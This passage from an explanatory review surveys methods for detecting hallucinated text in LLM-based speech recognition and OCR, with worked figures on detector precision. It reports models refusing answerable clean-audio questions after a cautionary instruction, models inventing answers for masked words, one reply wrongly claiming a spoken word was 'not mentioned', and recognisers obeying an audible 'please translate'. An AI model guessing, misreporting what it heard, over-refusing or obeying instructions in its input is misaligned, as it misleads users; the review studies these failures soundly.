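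Recognisers with a large language model as decoder have further ways to fail. They may translate a phrase spoken in a second language, or obey an audible "please translate" instead of writing it down. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, try to prevent this by giving the sound more influence over each token. Their method first limits the candidates to tokens that the model considers nearly as likely as its favourite, $y^{*}$:

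$$C=\{\,y:\log p(y)\ge\log p(y^{*})-0.6\,\}$$

A candidate must therefore be at least 55% as probable as the most probable token. The method then averages the audio vectors, weighted by the model's attention, and passes the result through the model's output layer. The candidate with the highest score from that layer becomes the next token.

If the model gives "back" a probability of 0.40 and "bass" 0.25, "bass" is 62.5% as probable, so it is a candidate and the acoustic score can determine the choice. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, "bass" is excluded however clearly the speaker said it. The method can therefore use the sound to choose between words that are close in probability, but not to replace a word the language model strongly favors. This limit is necessary because choosing by the acoustic score alone raised WER on ordinary speech by more than 600 percentage points.

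Kuang and colleagues tested the method on 8,800 cases in which a detector based on a language model had found a failure of this kind. After reranking, the detector no longer flagged 3,997 of them, or 45%. But only 1,152 of these, about 13% of the original 8,800, were now faithful transcripts. Another 2,080 contained ordinary recognition errors, and 765 were still hallucinations. The method changed error rates on normal speech by at most 0.15 percentage points.

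Turning a hallucination into an ordinary error can make it harder to notice, since a reader may spot an endless loop more easily than a wrong word. The method doesn't mark its changes. In one test it replaced 4% of the tokens, at points where the acoustic score and the language model favoured different tokens. Marking those points for review might be more useful than replacing the tokens silently, though Kuang and colleagues did not try this.

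### Comparing two transcribers

Another way to check a transcript is to compare it with one made by a different kind of system. A transcriber with a strong language prior tends to make different errors from one that works more closely from the letter shapes, and where the two disagree, at least one is wrong.

Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared two such systems on about 10,000 printed lines, mostly from eighteenth-century English books. They adapted both TrOCR, a model built for OCR, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, to this kind of print. Qwen got 2.5% of words wrong and TrOCR 3.9%, but Qwen's errors were harder to spot. It changed "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced" and "Groans of the Britains" to "Gentleman of the Britains", and it modernised "Antient" to "Ancient". A typical TrOCR error was "fummened" for "fummoned",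 the old spelling of "summoned" with a long s.

Vesalainen and colleagues did not test whether disagreement between the two systems could be used to detect errors, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If Qwen and TrOCR never made mistakes on the same word, they would disagree on about 6.4% of words. On a 400-word page, that is about 25 flagged words, of which 10 would be Qwen's errors and 15 TrOCR's. For someone using Qwen's transcript, about two in five flags would mark a real error.

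On a damaged page, the comparison is much less efficient. For the documents from the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues report a median WER of 5.0% for Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode and 22.4% for PP-OCRv5, the lowest among the traditional programs. A comparison would flag roughly a quarter of the words on a typical page, and Qwen would be right about most of them. Gardella and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of system, based on hints that they fail in different places, but say this needs more experiments.

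Some errors would produce no flag. For example, both systems in the eighteenth-century test wrote "Caesar" where the page had "Cæsar". TrOCR is also only relatively free of linguistic guessing, since it has a text-generating decoder and once replaced "inequality" with "incapable". A program such as Tesseract, which restored none of the scrambled English words in FaithC4, would make a cleaner contrast on clear print.

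Comparing several vision-language models is less promising for finding rewriting, because the models may all favor the same wording. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) uses agreement among such models to verify OCR. In one result, three models together scored 93.0, and the best of them alone scored 92.6. Such a small gain can be worthwhile for general accuracy, but it is not evidence that comparing the models would reveal their spelling corrections.

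### Asking another model to judge the transcript

Developers could give the finished transcript to a second language model and ask whether it makes sense. This is a reasonable way to detect nonsense but a poor way to check whether the recording supports the transcript, because invented text can be fluent and coherent, and the second model doesn't have the recording to compare it with.

In the HALAS results, Whisper's inventions were much harder to detect without a correct reference transcript. Jasiński and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash about Whisper's typical inventions and gave it ten examples. Its F1 was 58.7% when it could compare the transcript with a reference, but 32.8% when it saw the transcript alone. A list of known stock phrases also worked poorly without a reference, because people on earnings calls often do say "thank you". Its AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.78 when the program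 could check whether the speaker had really said the phrase.

Text alone can be enough when a recogniser fails by producing garble or repetition, as the ones that Sayed and colleagues damaged did.

The judge is also likely to flag accurate transcripts of nonsense, as well as some odd sentences that people can interpret. If it is allowed to block text, it could delete an exact transcript of "hungry action hippos fruit".

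Both problems become smaller if the judge can only add notes. Once the words have passed a support test, a mistaken note that a passage may not make sense is a minor nuisance, and a missed one still leaves the reader with an accurate transcript. The judge should have access to the surrounding conversation, because a password or a list of test words makes sense only in context. Developers should also ask it directly whether the passage is coherent, since models identify many more faults when asked than they report unprompted. They would need to test it on ordinary passages, verse and dialect as well as nonsense to find out how often it wrongly flags coherent text.

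### Asking the speaker to repeat

In a live conversation, a system that misses a word can ask for it again. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pardon?*, tested whether audio-language models do this. They paired each recording with a question and used noise to cover the word that answers it. As a control, they covered an unimportant word. The models received no instructions about missing information.

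A model got 1 point for identifying what was missing and asking for it, half a point for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing for any other reply. The averages below are out of 100, and the accuracy figures come from recordings in which the answer was still audible.

| Model | Short conversations: accuracy | Short conversations: repair score | Longer recordings: accuracy | Longer recordings: repair score |
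|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0 | 65.7% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4 | 43.8% | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0 | 53.5% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5% | 37.7 | 29.1% | 10.1 |

Most of the models that did well when the answer was audible also gave an answer when noise covered it. In one recording, a speaker mentions Miami and asks for the other person's favourite city. Noise covers the reply, "Boston", but the models named a city anyway. Qwen2-Audio had the second-highest repair score on short conversations, but it hardly ever answered correctly there, so its score probably reflects a general failure to answer. All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

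The repair score also gives credit to models that don't ask the speaker to repeat anything. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 50. In the paper's example of good behaviour, noise covers the word "steak", and none of the four replies asks the speaker to repeat it. One reply says the favourite food "is not mentioned in the audio", which is misleading because the speaker did mention it. A user who believed that reply would have no reason to repeat the word.

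Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering made little consistent difference. Covering a longer stretch around the missing word helped most of them, so a brief, local gap is the harder case. It is also the kind of gap a language model can most easily fill with something plausible.

*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary instruction with a learned one. The ordinary instruction told three models to answer if the audible evidence supported an option, and otherwise to reply "CANNOT DETERMINE". The learned one is a set of eight vectors inserted between the audio and the question, with the model unchanged. Training adjusted the vectors so that the model gave its usual answer on clean or moderately damaged recordings, and the refusal phrase on silence and on noise 100 times as powerful as the recording.

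These are the results on silent recordings and clean ones for two of the models, each on one set of questions:

| Model and condition | No instruction | Ordinary instruction | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni: answered over silence | 35.8% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni: refused on clean audio | 14.4% | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3: answered over silence | 100% | 99.8% | 5.3% |
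| Audio Flamingo 3: refused on clean audio | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary instruction halved how often Qwen answered questions about silent audio, but Qwen then also refused a third of the questions about clean recordings. On those recordings, its refusals rose by 19 points and its accuracy fell by about 11, from 54.2% to 43.3%, so more than half of the additional refusals replaced correct answers. The same instruction had almost no effect on Audio Flamingo 3.

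The learned vectors avoided both problems, but they had been trained on the same conditions, silence and extreme noise. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show a general ability to notice missing evidence. The training might even make a model less likely to notice it in a case like the covered "Boston". When random gaps covered up to 80% of a recording, the target was still the model's answer to the clean version, whether or not the gaps had removed the evidence for it. Testing the vectors on the recordings from *Pardon?* would show whether they encourage guessing there.

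### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when bad segments are rare. Suppose a hospital transcribes 10,000 segments and 1% of them, or 100, contain an invention. This is about the rate that Koenecke and colleagues found in their recordings of people with aphasia and a control group. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% catches 90 of the 100. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,900 good segments, which makes 495 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

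$$\frac{90}{90+495}\approx 15\%$$

If checking a flag takes 20 seconds, someone has to listen for more than three hours to find 90 inventions. That may be acceptable for medical records, but few people would do it for meeting minutes.

A second check of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. Suppose the system flags a segment only when both checks object. The second check confirms 90% of the 90 hits, which leaves 81, and 5% of the 495 false alarms, which leaves about 25. Now

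$$\frac{81}{81+25}\approx 77\%$$

of the flags are right, and checking them takes about 35 minutes. The price is that 19 inventions go unflagged instead of 10. Flagging a segment when either check objects would catch 99 of the 100, but with about 965 false alarms, so only 9% of the flags would be right.

The existing detectors are not this good. Judging by its published figures, the network that uses Whisper's decoder states flagged about 9% of the good segments in HALAS. At a sensitivity of 67%, only about 7% of its flags would be right if 1% of segments contained inventions. Barański and colleagues chose HALAS segments on which the seven recognisers disagreed, so the false-alarm rate may be lower on easier recordings.

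It is also doubtful that different detectors fail independently. Jasiński and colleagues compared three detectors, based on text statistics, a language model and the decoder's states, which caught about 73%, 51% and 67% of the inventions respectively. If their failures had been independent, all three would have missed about 4% of the inventions and caught about 25%. In fact, all three missed 12% and caught 39%, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same inventions.

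False alarms can overlap in the same way, because several detectors may flag the same noisy but correctly transcribed segment. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 would remain. Even with 81 hits, only 25% of the flags would then be correct, instead of 77%.

Checking with a second recogniser has a similar weakness. In HALAS, all seven recognisers had 13 invented phrases in common, including "you", "okay" and "thank you". Two recognisers could therefore invent the same words over the same noise, and their agreement would look like confirmation. HALAS can't show how often this happens, because its selection method favoured segments on which the recognisers disagreed.

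Checks that use different evidence should overlap less. A voice detector has no language prior, so it shouldn't accept "thank you" in a recording of an empty room merely because the phrase is common. But it can't catch an extra word within real speech. Almost all the inventions that all three of Jasiński and colleagues' detectors missed were single short words of this kind, such as "was" or "the".
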